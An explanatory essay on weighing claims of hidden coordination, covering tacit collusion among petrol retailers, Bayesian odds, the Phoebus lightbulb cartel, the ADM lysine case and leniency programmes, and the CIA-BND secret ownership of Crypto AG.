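# When to Believe Claims of Hidden Coordination

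## What is hidden coordination, and what else produces the same pattern?

Hidden coordination is two or more parties acting on an agreement that they conceal from the people it affects. Examples include competing firms that form a cartel by meeting privately to fix a price, an intelligence agency that runs a business through a front company, and election officials who jointly falsify a count. Courts, historians and journalists have proved that some suspected agreements were real, but many others never existed.

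Outsiders usually see only the supposed effects of a hidden agreement, such as prices that rise together, missing files, or officials who all give the same account. Any of these can also happen without one.

### Agreement, secrecy and more than one party

A cashier who steals from the till alone is hiding something but not coordinating with anyone. If the bookkeeper agrees to hide the shortfall, the two are engaged in hidden coordination. Two airlines that announce a joint timetable are coordinating openly, so the definition does not apply to them.

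The requirement of an agreement is harder to apply because rivals can keep prices high by watching and responding to one another without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Paul de Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, illustrates this in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion* with two ice-cream sellers on a beach. Each sets a price every morning and can see the other's. Either could undercut the other and have one very good day, but the rival would probably cut its price the next morning and the gain would disappear. So both keep their prices high without discussing it. This harms buyers much as a cartel would, but EU and Dutch competition rules do not forbid it, because a violation requires evidence of agreement or communication.

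Some cases are borderline. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, describes petrol retailers who tell one another their pricing plans in secret calls, under code names, but never commit to anything and sometimes don't follow the plans. Australian law treats this as a "concerted practice", a separate category that falls short of a cartel. It still seems to fit the definition of hidden coordination above, because people who regularly act on one another's secret notices have agreed on something, even if nobody has promised anything.

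The definition doesn't require a bad purpose. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) points out that the African National Congress conspired against apartheid for decades. Friends who plan a surprise party also meet every condition.

### Two uses of "conspiracy theory"

From here on, "conspiracy theory" means any explanation of an event by a secret plot, whether true or false. Most people use the term more negatively. In *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Reuter (2021) asked 50 people to name three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. By three coders' counts, between 66% and 74% of participants gave a negative judgement such as "untrue", "far-fetched" or "crazy". Only four people mentioned a conspiracy. Napolitano and Reuter also collected 68,640 Reddit comments that contained the term. Of the 50 adjectives that most often came directly before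 it, 25 were negative, compared with six of 50 for "theory" alone. The survey was small, but the Reddit results agree with it.

Philosophers have mostly preferred a neutral definition of "conspiracy theory". Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) defines it as an explanation that attributes a historical event to a small group acting in secret, and gives Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair as cases where such groups really did act. A pejorative definition excludes such cases. In 2019, Wikipedia's entry required that other explanations be more probable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* notes that Watergate does not count under that wording.

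The pejorative sense also has a practical problem. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, note that anyone who builds falsehood into the definition has to establish the truth before using the word. Their example is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to discredit political activists. Activists suspected something like it in the 1960s, and proof came when a group stole documents from an FBI office and gave them to the press. Under the pejorative definition, their suspicion either stopped being a conspiracy theory when the documents came out or had never been one.

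Napolitano and Reuter draw the opposite lesson from their data. They would keep the negative meaning of "conspiracy theory", which is the one most people have in mind, and use "conspiratorial explanation" for the neutral idea. Either choice works, but it is important to use one sense throughout because, according to Thorpe and Kallestrup's *Genuine Generalism*, part of the dispute over whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class is merely verbal, with each side right about what it means by the term.

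### Three petrol stations

A small town has three petrol stations under different owners. One Thursday morning, all three charge six cents a litre more than the day before. A driver who passes all of them concludes that the owners have fixed the price.

Perhaps they have. But there are at least six rival explanations, meaning accounts of the same facts that need no secret agreement.

The most ordinary explanation is a common cause, such as an overnight rise in wholesale petrol prices that each owner passed on. Evidence for this would include supplier invoices, unchanged margins (the gap between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges), and the same rise in towns whose owners have no link to these three. The Competition Council of Latvia (2026) made roughly these checks after fuel prices there jumped in early 2026. Retailers' purchase costs had risen about 39% for petrol and 70% for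 diesel, margins did not appear to be behind the increase, and prices in neighbouring countries had moved in much the same way. The council found no sign of collusion, though its study was preliminary and drew on information from the retailers themselves. The study also explains only the change in prices, not their level, since a cartel would pass on higher oil prices too. Britain's competition authority, the CMA (2026), considered the change and the level separately. It found no evidence that retailers had changed their pricing strategies to exploit that year's oil shock, but it remained worried that competition was weak.

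Or the owners may have the same incentives. Suppose that Thursday opens a holiday weekend. More people are driving, and, as the Ohio Attorney General's *Competition Matters* explains, stations can then charge more without selling less. Each owner can work this out alone and raise the price. This looks more like collusion than a cost increase does, because margins go up. A useful comparison is a nearby town with only one station. If that station also raised its price on Thursday, the holiday was reason enough, since its owner had no local rival to collude with.

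Imitation can also produce this pattern. Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, so an owner can read a competitor's new price from the road and match it within minutes without any agreement, as the Ohio Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes. The times of the price changes would help identify imitation, for example if one station changed at 6:10, the next at 6:40 and a third at 7:30. In Galway, Ireland, a motorists' spokesman found it "deeply suspicious" that stations' prices moved "like line dancers". The competition authority found that the stations watched one another closely but found no evidence of price fixing, according to PYMNTS's *Competition Authority Rules Out Gas Station Price Fixing in Galway*.

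Imitation can become tacit collusion if it goes on long enough. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 15 years of daily prices from every petrol station in Perth, Australia. Until April 2009, the big price jumps fell on various days of the week. After that, the vast majority fell on Thursdays. From March 2010, the daily cuts between jumps also settled at two cents a litre, and the average margin went from 4.85 to 10.01 cents. Some of that increase was a national trend, but Perth's margin still grew by up to 3.49 cents relative to other Australian cities. Byrne and de Roos trace the shift to BP, the largest retailer, which led the price rises and experimented to see whether rivals would follow. Price data cannot rule out private communication, but on their account the public prices were enough for the retailers to coordinate.

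Norway may have a similar case. Its competition authority believes the big chains tacitly coordinate their price jumps by following one another, while the head of the industry body says competition is strong, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* (2026). Pricing software can apparently lead to tacit coordination too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found that in German towns with two stations, margins rose 28% when both adopted the software, and that prices did not change where a station had no local rival. Margins did not rise when only one of the two adopted it, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

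An open agreement would also explain the morning's price rise. The evidence for it might be a notice on every pump announcing that the owners are charging six cents extra until the town repairs its flooded road. Such an agreement isn't hidden, but it could still be illegal. The FTC, one of the US agencies that enforce competition law, allows no defence to a plain price-fixing agreement, however reasonable the price. Public statements can also help firms line up their prices without an announced deal. For this reason the Norwegian Competition Authority has barred two fuel chains since 2020, and now a third, from publishing indicative list prices on their websites.

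We can estimate how often prices would jump together by chance. Stations in Perth with regular price cycles raised prices by six cents or more about every 8.8 days. If three stations did this independently, the probability that all three would jump on a given day would be (1/8.8)³, or about one in 681, so a single town would see it roughly every 22 months. That makes chance a poor explanation for this town, though a year of records in which the stations otherwise changed prices on unrelated days would make it more plausible. Repeated matches are weaker evidence against chance than they seem, because if three owners each choose a fixed weekday for price changes at random, they will all choose the same day in one town out of 49, and drivers there will see a match every week.

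The last alternative explanation is selective noticing. In a thousand towns like this one, the one-in-681 coincidence would happen somewhere on most days, and the driver who complains lives in a town where it did. She may also have forgotten the mornings when the prices differed, or ignored a fourth station that held its price. The remedy is a complete log of prices, kept from before anyone suspected coordination.

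According to the FTC, evidence that the operators discussed raising prices and agreed on a common plan would favour the driver's explanation. Real price-fixing cases have depended on such evidence.

### Bayes' rule

Several of the rivals predict exactly what the driver saw. Bayes' rule is the standard way to take account of that, and its odds form fits on one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

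A claim's prior odds are its odds before counting the evidence in hand. A good source for them is the base rate, which is how often something occurs in a relevant class of cases. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds after counting the evidence. According to the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, the rule removes subjectivity from how the odds are updated, but not from the starting figures.

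Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 in every 1,000 towns like this one have a petrol cartel. The base rate is 5%, and the prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that when one station raises its price, the other two match it the same morning 90% of the time in towns with a cartel and 60% of the time in towns without one, because shared costs and copying also lead stations to match prices. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds after a matched price rise are 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%.

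So the driver's discovery has raised the probability of a cartel from 5% to 7%. Matching prices turn up in 45 of the 50 cartel towns, but also in 570 of the 950 others, so only 45 of the 615 towns with matching prices have a cartel. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes' rule* warns that even fairly strong evidence can leave a rare thing improbable, and that many false positives make the evidence weak to begin with. The driver reasoned from "a cartel would make the prices match" to "matching prices mean a cartel", a reversal known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy.

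Suppose the 90% and the 60% are averages over two equally common kinds of morning, those when the wholesale price of petrol has just jumped and those when it hasn't. After a jump, all three stations always move together, with or without a cartel. On other mornings, they match 80% of the time with a cartel and 20% without. If the wholesale price jumped on Wednesday night, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a cartel stays at 5%. If it didn't, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 17%.

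Matching prices on the morning after a wholesale jump are therefore no evidence of a cartel, even though a cartel would produce them. That fit supplies only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator is the probability of seeing the same prices without a cartel, which is just as high. Perth is an even clearer case. The law there requires stations to send the government their prices by 2 pm and post them at 6 am the next day, so every station's price changes at the same hour whether or not its owner has agreed to anything. The shared timing has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

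A rival explanation has to be plausible. A prankster who hacked all three signs would fully explain the matching prices, but this hardly helps the owners, because pranksters almost never do that. The denominator of the ratio averages the probability of the evidence over all the ways the claim could be false, weighted by how likely each one is, so a far-fetched alternative adds almost nothing.

We can weigh evidence of contact in the same way. Suppose phone records show that the three owners rang one another on Wednesday night, and wholesale prices had not moved. Suppose also that such calls before a matching price rise are forty times as common in cartel towns as in other towns. The odds of a cartel then rise from 4:19 to 160:19, or a probability of about 89%. This result depends mostly on the factor of forty, which would be far smaller if the owners ran the local football club together and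 rang one another every Wednesday.

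## How do secret cartels work, and how are they found out?

The owners' phone calls mattered so much in the petrol example because most cartels cannot run without contact between members. The economist George Stigler explained why in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), an article about markets with only a few sellers.

Like the ice-cream sellers on the beach, each member of a cartel can gain by undercutting the rest, and the gain lasts longer if the others don't notice. Where price-fixing is illegal, members can't go to court over a broken deal, so they have to enforce it themselves, which requires finding out who is cheating.

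In a made-up example, four firms agree on a price, and each sells 100 tonnes a month at a profit of $100 a tonne, earning $10,000. One firm secretly offers a $10 discount and doubles its sales, so it earns 200 × $90 = $18,000 a month, a gain of $8,000. When the others find out, they cut their own prices for a year, and everyone's profit drops to $20 a tonne. The cheat, back at 100 tonnes, now earns $2,000 a month, $8,000 less than under the agreement. Cheating therefore pays only if it goes unnoticed for more than twelve months. If the others notice after one month, the cheat has gained $8,000 and will lose $96,000.

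A cartel depends partly on how quickly its members notice secret price cuts. Stigler thought that watching prices works poorly, because a seller can disguise a discount as a rebate or generous credit. Sales are harder to disguise, since a secret discounter takes customers from the other members. He concluded that fixing market shares is the most effective way to stop secret price cuts, provided members can check one another's output. He also expected collusion to work best against buyers who publish the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

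When cartel members agree on market shares, report sales and punish members who cheat, they create witnesses or documents. The amount of evidence depends on the market. Perth's petrol stations could watch one another's signs and may have needed no contact at all. Makers of an industrial chemical negotiate privately with each customer, so they have to tell one another much more.

### The lightbulb cartel

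In 1921 several European lamp makers formed a cartel to regulate prices, but it collapsed in early 1924. In *United States v. General Electric Co*, the US federal judge Forman (1949) reproduced letters from J. M. Woodward, who represented General Electric's international arm in Europe. Woodward reported that the cartel, "based purely on a price schedule", had broken down in February, and that William Meinhardt of the German maker Osram had come to agree that a price schedule was useless by itself, a point Stigler made forty years later.

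The makers then negotiated a much fuller agreement, known as Phoebus. Forman says they signed it in Zurich on 20 December 1924. In an article reposted in *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Baudin, 2014), the media scholar Markus Krajewski describes a founding meeting in Geneva on 23 December. The company that ran the cartel was based in Geneva, according to *The Incandescent Lamp Cartel and Economic Nationalism* (Hidvégi, 2007), which draws on the archive of the Hungarian member, Tungsram. The other leading members were Osram, Philips of the Netherlands, the French Compagnie des Lampes and a group of British firms. General Electric stayed out because it expected antitrust trouble, but several of its foreign subsidiaries signed, and it held shares in the leading members. Hidvégi estimates that General Electric and the cartel together controlled 80 to 90% of the world market.

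The members of the Phoebus cartel divided the world outside the United States and Canada into home countries, reserved for the local manufacturer, and common territory, where all of them could sell. They based quotas on each firm's sales in 1922/23. Osram got 27.5%, Philips about 25% and Tungsram 5.6%. Firms that exceeded their quotas faced steeply rising penalties, and a tribunal settled disputes. Regular "local meetings" set the prices for each group of countries. The members withheld machinery and technical information from outsiders and launched cheap brands in price wars against them.

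Members can also cheat on quality, since a bulb that lasts twice as long for the same price is in effect a discount. To prevent this, Phoebus set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs. Krajewski, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence*, found that every factory had to send samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland and pay a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard for their type. The average life of a standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34.

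Some members tried to get around this by supplying bulbs built for a higher voltage, which last longer on ordinary mains because the filament runs cooler. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to an executive at International General Electric that the practice was having "a most detrimental influence on the total turnover" of the members.

Phoebus was only partly hidden. During the negotiations, Woodward asked Meinhardt and Philips to keep most of their staff out of the talks and to make the rest keep quiet. Yet Meinhardt published a book in 1932 that presented the cartel as a sensible answer to disorder in the industry, and in 1937 a manager at the American firm Sylvania described the cartel to a colleague as a plain fact of the trade. Members still wanted to hide the details. Also in 1937, the joint owners of a lamp company in China worried about boycotts and government reprisals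 if people learned how much of the market the company held.

The detail came out because the US government sued General Electric in January 1941. Philips became a defendant because its officers had fled from the Nazis to America, where the government could serve papers on them. The government called few witnesses and relied mostly on documents from the companies' own files.

Krajewski found out about the cartel by an odder route. Phoebus appears near a talking lightbulb in Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), and The Paris Review's *Planned Obsolescence* (2014) says its writer assumed the cartel was fictional. Krajewski knew that Pynchon mixes fact with fiction and decided to check.

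### Did the cartel shorten bulb life to sell more bulbs?

In the famous story about Phoebus, the contract, quotas, tests and fines are well documented. But people who have looked closely at the motive for the 1,000-hour standard disagree about it.

Krajewski believes the motive was sales. He reports that a household bulb in 1924 could easily burn for 2,500 hours, and he found correspondence between the cartel's factories and laboratories about how to shorten that life. The makers said that shorter-lived bulbs gave better light. Krajewski was unconvinced, because they did not try to develop bulbs that were both bright and long-lived. The testing and fines are weak evidence of the motive, since a group that only wanted uniform quality would also test bulbs and fine members whose bulbs missed the standard. Philips's letter is much better evidence, because in it he objected to long-life lamps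 for hurting turnover.

Forman's judgment against General Electric gives the story less support than one might expect. The government argued that General Electric had deliberately made its products worse, and offered three examples:

- **Household bulbs.** The government said General Electric could have sold a 60-watt bulb giving 24 lumens (a measure of light) per watt instead of 14. Forman rejected this, because the higher figure did not refer to 60-watt bulbs.
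- **Flashlight bulbs.** These once lasted as long as three batteries, then two. In 1932 General Electric's engineers studied a cut to one, and a manager estimated that it would raise the company's flashlight business by about 60%. The company answered that the new bulbs would be brighter and that light would cost the user less.
- **Christmas tree bulbs.** General Electric discouraged dealers from replacing its 500-hour tree bulb with a 2,000-hour night light that fitted the same socket. It argued that the night light was too dim and too fragile for the job.

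Forman found that profit had been General Electric's "paramount concern" in the flashlight and Christmas tree cases. He found only that the company had the power to decide how long lamps in general should last, which he counted as a sign of monopoly. He also noted that a brighter lamp has a shorter life. His finding on motive therefore covers two minor products of an American firm that had not signed the Phoebus agreement.

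In 1951, Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission rejected the claim that the Phoebus cartel had shortened the life of light bulbs to sell more of them. *Phoebus cartel*, an archived encyclopedia entry, quotes the commission's finding that makers had designed general household lamps for a minimum average life of 1,000 hours both before and after the agreement. The commission reasoned that no single life could suit every user, so any standard had to be a compromise.

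This is hard to reconcile with a fall from 1,800 hours to 1,205, though both could be true if British bulbs were already near 1,000 hours and those made elsewhere were not. The commission did find collusion. The responsible minister told Parliament that it had reported common prices, sales quotas with penalties and a blacklist to enforce retail prices, and had judged pre-war profits unduly high (Hansard, 1951). But it also noted that nobody had offered it evidence for the charge about bulb life, so it presumably never saw the letters that Krajewski later read. *Competition and Innovation in 1950's Britain* (Broadberry and Crafts, 2000) reports that Charles Rowley, a critic of the early commission, thought it too easily persuaded that cartels were good for innovation, and that electric lamps were one of his examples.

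### What a longer life costs

The engineering does favour the commission up to a point. A hotter filament turns more of its electricity into light, but it also evaporates faster. Lamp engineers describe this with rules of thumb that hold for small changes in voltage V:

life ∝ V^−13, light ∝ V^3.4, power ∝ V^1.6

Light per watt therefore rises with V^(3.4 − 1.6) = V^1.8. To make a 1,000-hour bulb last 2,500 hours, a maker has to run the filament as if the voltage were about 7% lower (2.5^(−1/13) = 0.932). Light per watt then falls by about 12% (0.932^1.8 = 0.881).

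The least certain of these exponents is the 13, for which published values run from about 12 to 16. The loss is 13% at 12 and 10% at 16, so the answer doesn't change much. Lamptech, a lighting reference site, reports that a 2,000-hour bulb loses 15 to 20% of its light. The formulas give 17% if the maker runs the same filament cooler, which also cuts its power use by 8%. If the bulb still draws its full wattage, they predict a loss of only 9%, well below Lamptech's figure, and a longer life then reduces the light by more than the 12% suggests.

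A buyer's total cost includes both bulbs and electricity. To match the light of a 60-watt, 1,000-hour bulb, a 2,500-hour bulb has to draw about 68 watts. Over 2,500 hours it uses an extra 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) but saves one and a half bulbs. The 1,000-hour bulb is therefore cheaper if a bulb costs less than about 13.5 kWh of electricity. General Electric made a similar argument in court, that two 100-watt bulbs lasting 750 hours each cost the user less than one designed for 1,500 hours. By the same formulas, this is true if a bulb costs less than about 15 kWh of electricity.

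But the cartel also controlled the price of bulbs. The more a bulb costs, the longer the buyer wants it to last, so a life that suits buyers in a competitive market may be too short for buyers paying cartel prices. When bulb life fell from 1,800 hours to 1,205, people needed 49% more bulbs for the same hours of use. In return, according to the formulas, they got about 6% more light per watt.

The makers also kept improving their product. In 1935 the British manufacturers' association announced bulbs with a doubly coiled filament, which gave much more light for the same current and still lasted 1,000 hours on average, according to Commercial Motor's *New Lamps for Old* (1935). They used the improvement to make bulbs brighter rather than longer-lasting, as we would expect under either account of their motives.

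Proving that the Phoebus agreement existed doesn't prove that its members shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs, or that buyers ended up worse off. Philips's letter makes the sales motive quite likely, at least in his case. Whether buyers were worse off depends on what they paid for bulbs and electricity, and 1,000 hours could have been a reasonable figure even if some of those who enforced it were thinking about sales. People who have just learned that a cartel was real tend to accept everything else they hear about it, but each further claim needs its own evidence.

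### The lysine tapes

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. Until 1991 a few Japanese and South Korean firms dominated the market. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, opened a very large plant in Decatur, Illinois, and prices roughly halved. In June 1992 ADM's executives met their main Japanese rivals, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, in Mexico City and agreed to raise prices. Prices recovered for some months and then fell again, because the firms had not agreed on how much each could sell.

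As in the lamp industry, a price agreement without quotas had failed among the lysine producers. In October 1993 Michael Andreas, ADM's vice-chairman, met an Ajinomoto executive in Irvine, California, and warned him that ADM would use its spare capacity to flood the market unless the others gave it a larger share. The firms then agreed how much each would sell. Each reported its monthly sales to Ajinomoto, and any firm that sold more than its quota for the year was to buy lysine from those that had sold less. To explain their meetings, they drew up a false agenda listing subjects they did not discuss, such as animal rights and the environment.

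We know this in such detail because one of the participants was recording it for the FBI. Kurt Eichenwald's *The Informant* (2000) describes how that happened. In 1992 Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, told his superiors that an Ajinomoto employee had arranged the sabotage of the plant and was demanding $10 million to end it. ADM's chairman called in the FBI. Whitacre had made the story up, but with agents asking questions and his wife pressing him to be honest, he told an agent in November 1992 that ADM was fixing prices.

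Whitacre taped meetings and phone calls for about two and a half years, and the FBI filmed some of the meetings with a camera hidden in a lamp. On one recording, ADM's president tells Ajinomoto's people that "our competitors are our friends and our customers are the enemy". Agents raided ADM in June 1995. The company pleaded guilty the next year and paid $100 million, $70 million for the lysine cartel and $30 million for one in citric acid. In 1998 a jury convicted Andreas, Whitacre and a third ADM executive, Terrance Wilson.

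Whitacre was a nearly worthless witness. He had invented the sabotage and stolen about $9 million from ADM, much of it while he was working with the FBI. Because of the theft, he lost his immunity and received a longer prison sentence than the men he had exposed. A case built on his word would probably have failed, but the tapes did not depend on his honesty, because anyone could listen to what the other executives had said.

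### Leniency, complaints and investigations

Few cartels have a member who secretly records meetings for investigators, so governments run leniency programmes, under which a member that reports the cartel escapes punishment or gets a lighter one. The United States started one in 1978 and received about one application a year. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that the department was not already investigating. It also extended immunity to employees who cooperate. Applications rose to more than one a month.

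The programme works by making each member afraid that another will report first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm expects to earn another $20 million from its cartel and would pay a $100 million fine if caught. If the chance that investigators find the cartel by themselves is 10%, the expected fine is $10 million, and the firm keeps quiet. If the firm also thinks there is a 25% chance that another member will report first, the chance of being caught rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.75) = 32.5%, and the expected fine to $32.5 million. That is more than the firm expects to earn, so it does better by reporting, and the other members can make the same calculation.

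The first firm to report a cartel can save a very large sum. In 1999 the French firm Rhône-Poulenc avoided a fine by exposing a worldwide vitamin cartel, for which the Swiss firm Roche paid a $500 million fine in the United States. In 2016 the European Commission excused the truck maker MAN from a fine of about €1.2 billion. But leniency can help a cartel, which may use the threat of reporting to keep its members in line. Firms may also report mainly cartels that are already failing, in which case leniency programmes reveal less about the successful ones.

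For about two decades, big cartels came to light mainly through leniency. Scott Hammond, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2010 that over 90% of US antitrust fines since 1996 came from investigations that leniency applicants had assisted. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that most of the European Commission's cartel cases had begun with a leniency application. But applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021, according to OECD figures covering competition authorities in dozens of countries. One likely reason is that leniency protects a firm from the fine, but customers can still sue it for damages. A firm that sells in many countries may also have to apply separately in each.

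Comparable counts are scarce for the other routes, such as a complaint from a buyer. In 1959 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, announced that makers of heavy electrical equipment had sent it identical sealed bids. The Justice Department then prosecuted firms including General Electric and Westinghouse, and in 1961 a judge sent seven executives to jail. The Authority opened its bids in public, like the buyers Stigler would later describe, and in this case the publicity helped to catch the colluding firms.

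Authorities also find cartels through their own work. Some run statistical tests on prices and bids, and investigating one cartel often leads to another. The lysine raid led investigators to the citric acid cartel. Roche had been a member of that one too, and questioning the company about it helped lead them to the vitamin cartel.

With fewer firms coming forward, some governments are offering individuals more money for information. Britain's CMA raised its maximum reward for information about a cartel from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In 2025 the US Justice Department began offering informants 15 to 30% of the criminal fine when it recovers at least $1 million. A sales manager or a secretary can therefore gain by talking even when every firm in the cartel prefers to stay silent.

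## How have intelligence agencies hidden operations, and for how long?

We should expect intelligence agencies to keep secrets longer than cartels do. A cartel member can escape a fine by talking, but an intelligence officer can go to prison for it and may get a medal for keeping quiet. Agencies can also classify their records, and they have enough money to buy a company outright. In at least one well-documented case, the secret lasted about fifty years.

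### The purchase of Crypto AG

For much of the twentieth century, many governments encrypted their diplomatic and military messages with machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune from a portable cipher machine for the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951 he agreed over dinner with his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. From 1960 the CIA paid him under a written agreement.

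In June 1970, when Hagelin was nearly 80, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, each paying half. Most of what we know about the deal comes from two internal histories that Miller (2020) used in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation. CIA historians finished one in 2004, and German officials compiled the other in 2008. Both come from the services that ran the operation, so their boasts about its success may be exaggerated.

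Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* traces the layers of ownership that hid the purchase of Crypto AG by the CIA and the BND. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, fronted for the holding company. The owners held bearer shares, which belong to whoever possesses the paper, so no register listed their names. The lawyers believed the owner was a trust company in Munich, which in turn believed it was acting for the West German office that managed federal property. That office was a cover for the BND, which passed half the shares to the CIA under a separate memorandum. If anyone investigated further, the electronics firm Siemens was ready to pose as the owner.

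This is compartmentalisation, which means dividing a secret so that most participants know only their own part. The lawyers may have guessed that something was odd, since the BND's history describes their fee as payment "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". But they didn't know about the CIA's role, so they could not have revealed it.

### How the machines gave up their secrets

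The type of cipher machine that Crypto AG sold produces a stream of characters that looks random and adds it to the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and subtracts it. Write P for a stretch of the message, K for the stream and C for the encrypted result:

C = P + K

If the stream repeats, the machine adds the same K to two different stretches, P₁ and P₂. An eavesdropper who subtracts one encrypted stretch from the other gets

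C₁ − C₂ = P₁ − P₂

The stream has cancelled out. What remains is the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, which codebreakers can often untangle.

In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, realized that a designer could make an electronic circuit whose output looked endless but repeated at short intervals. Crypto AG then sold at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. The partners wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that the company could pass off as mistakes if a customer found them.

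Accounts differ on how many countries bought the machines. Miller counts more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives "over sixty". The larger figure covers all customers, including those that got secure machines. The smaller one is close to the 62 countries that Crypto Museum lists as known targets, though it thinks its list is incomplete. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company. Iran did, and according to the CIA's history, American codebreakers could read 80 to 90% of its messages.

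The company's own engineers were the hardest people to deceive. Sture Nyberg, who ran the firm, was the only board member appointed after the sale who knew of the CIA's involvement, and it was kept from the staff, who numbered more than 250 by the mid-1970s. Managers let them think that the odd designs came from Siemens under a consulting arrangement. When engineers asked why they couldn't fix obvious flaws, the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, told a few of them that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They assumed he meant restrictions by the German government, which was partly true, so they asked no further questions.

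In 1977 Wagner fired the head of research, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had repaired the Syrians' machines. The CIA was furious with Wagner because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll and quiet. Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left by choice.

### Warnings that did not end it

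That same year, Frutiger told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. Both claims were true, and he made them seven years after the purchase. Our source for his complaint is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

The police asked the army's signals office for help. In 1982 the office finally obtained a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. The next year it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although it had found that the circuit did not match the user manual. A rigged machine would be expected to give an inconclusive result, since the designers wanted their weaknesses to look like errors, but an untampered machine with a careless manual could have given the same result.

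Customers had suspicions too. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina concluded that its machines were insecure. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician whom the CIA and BND had recruited, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the main machines were unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan announced that he had precise evidence of Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco. Every other user of the same machines could infer from this that somebody could probably read their messages.

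Iran acted on its suspicions in March 1992, when it arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen. He knew nothing about the rigging. Iran held him for about nine months, until the company paid a million dollars, which the BND had secretly supplied. The company then dismissed him, and he began telling journalists that Iran might have been right.

The Swiss police investigated again in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 others connected with Crypto AG, but only two could report any tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. But the chief of Switzerland's foreign intelligence service and one or two colleagues had known who owned the company since autumn 1993. The service told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind Crypto AG, and it did not tell its own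 minister what it knew. The GPDel judged that the service had no authority to put its access to intelligence ahead of a criminal inquiry.

The publicity frightened the BND, which sold its half to the CIA. In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published more damaging evidence. Minutes from August 1975 placed Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptologist, at a design meeting with Crypto AG and Motorola. She attended as a consultant from a front company. Crypto AG, which the two agencies had bought 25 years earlier, called the story "pure invention" and said it repeated tales going back 25 years or more, according to *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a mailing list post.

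At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG. Iran soon started buying again. Switching suppliers did not guarantee protection from surveillance, because Western intelligence services influenced many of the other manufacturers. Egypt had lost patience with Crypto AG in the 1980s and turned to an Austrian firm that the BND also controlled.

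The operation lost most of its usefulness as encryption moved from hardware to software. In 2018 the CIA sold the company's assets. On 11 February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported who had owned it. The GPDel later examined the CIA's history of the operation and had no doubt that the document was authentic, although it found several errors about Switzerland.

### What could a careful outsider have concluded in 1996?

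Most of the public evidence was available by September 1996 in Der Spiegel's *Wer ist der befugte Vierte?* (1996). The article reported the 1975 minutes and quoted a Motorola engineer who remembered Mackebee as a "consultant". A former employee, using the pseudonym Ernst Polzer, described how German and American officials dictated the encryption methods. The article also reported that one director, who lived in Munich, had held all but six of the company's 6,000 shares in 1982, and that another said he had sat on the board for Siemens.

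The best evidence against Crypto AG was the minutes of a meeting, written by an employee twenty years before the scandal. An engineer at another firm confirmed that the visitor they named was an NSA cryptologist. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for her to help design a Swiss firm's machines while posing as a private consultant. The insider testimony was weaker than it looked, because two apparently independent insiders were probably the same man. Crypto Museum reports a belief that Polzer was Frutiger, who had also appeared on Swiss television in 1994 with his identity hidden. Der Spiegel found the company's out-of-court settlement with Bühler suspicious, but it was weak evidence, since an honest firm might also pay to end bad publicity.

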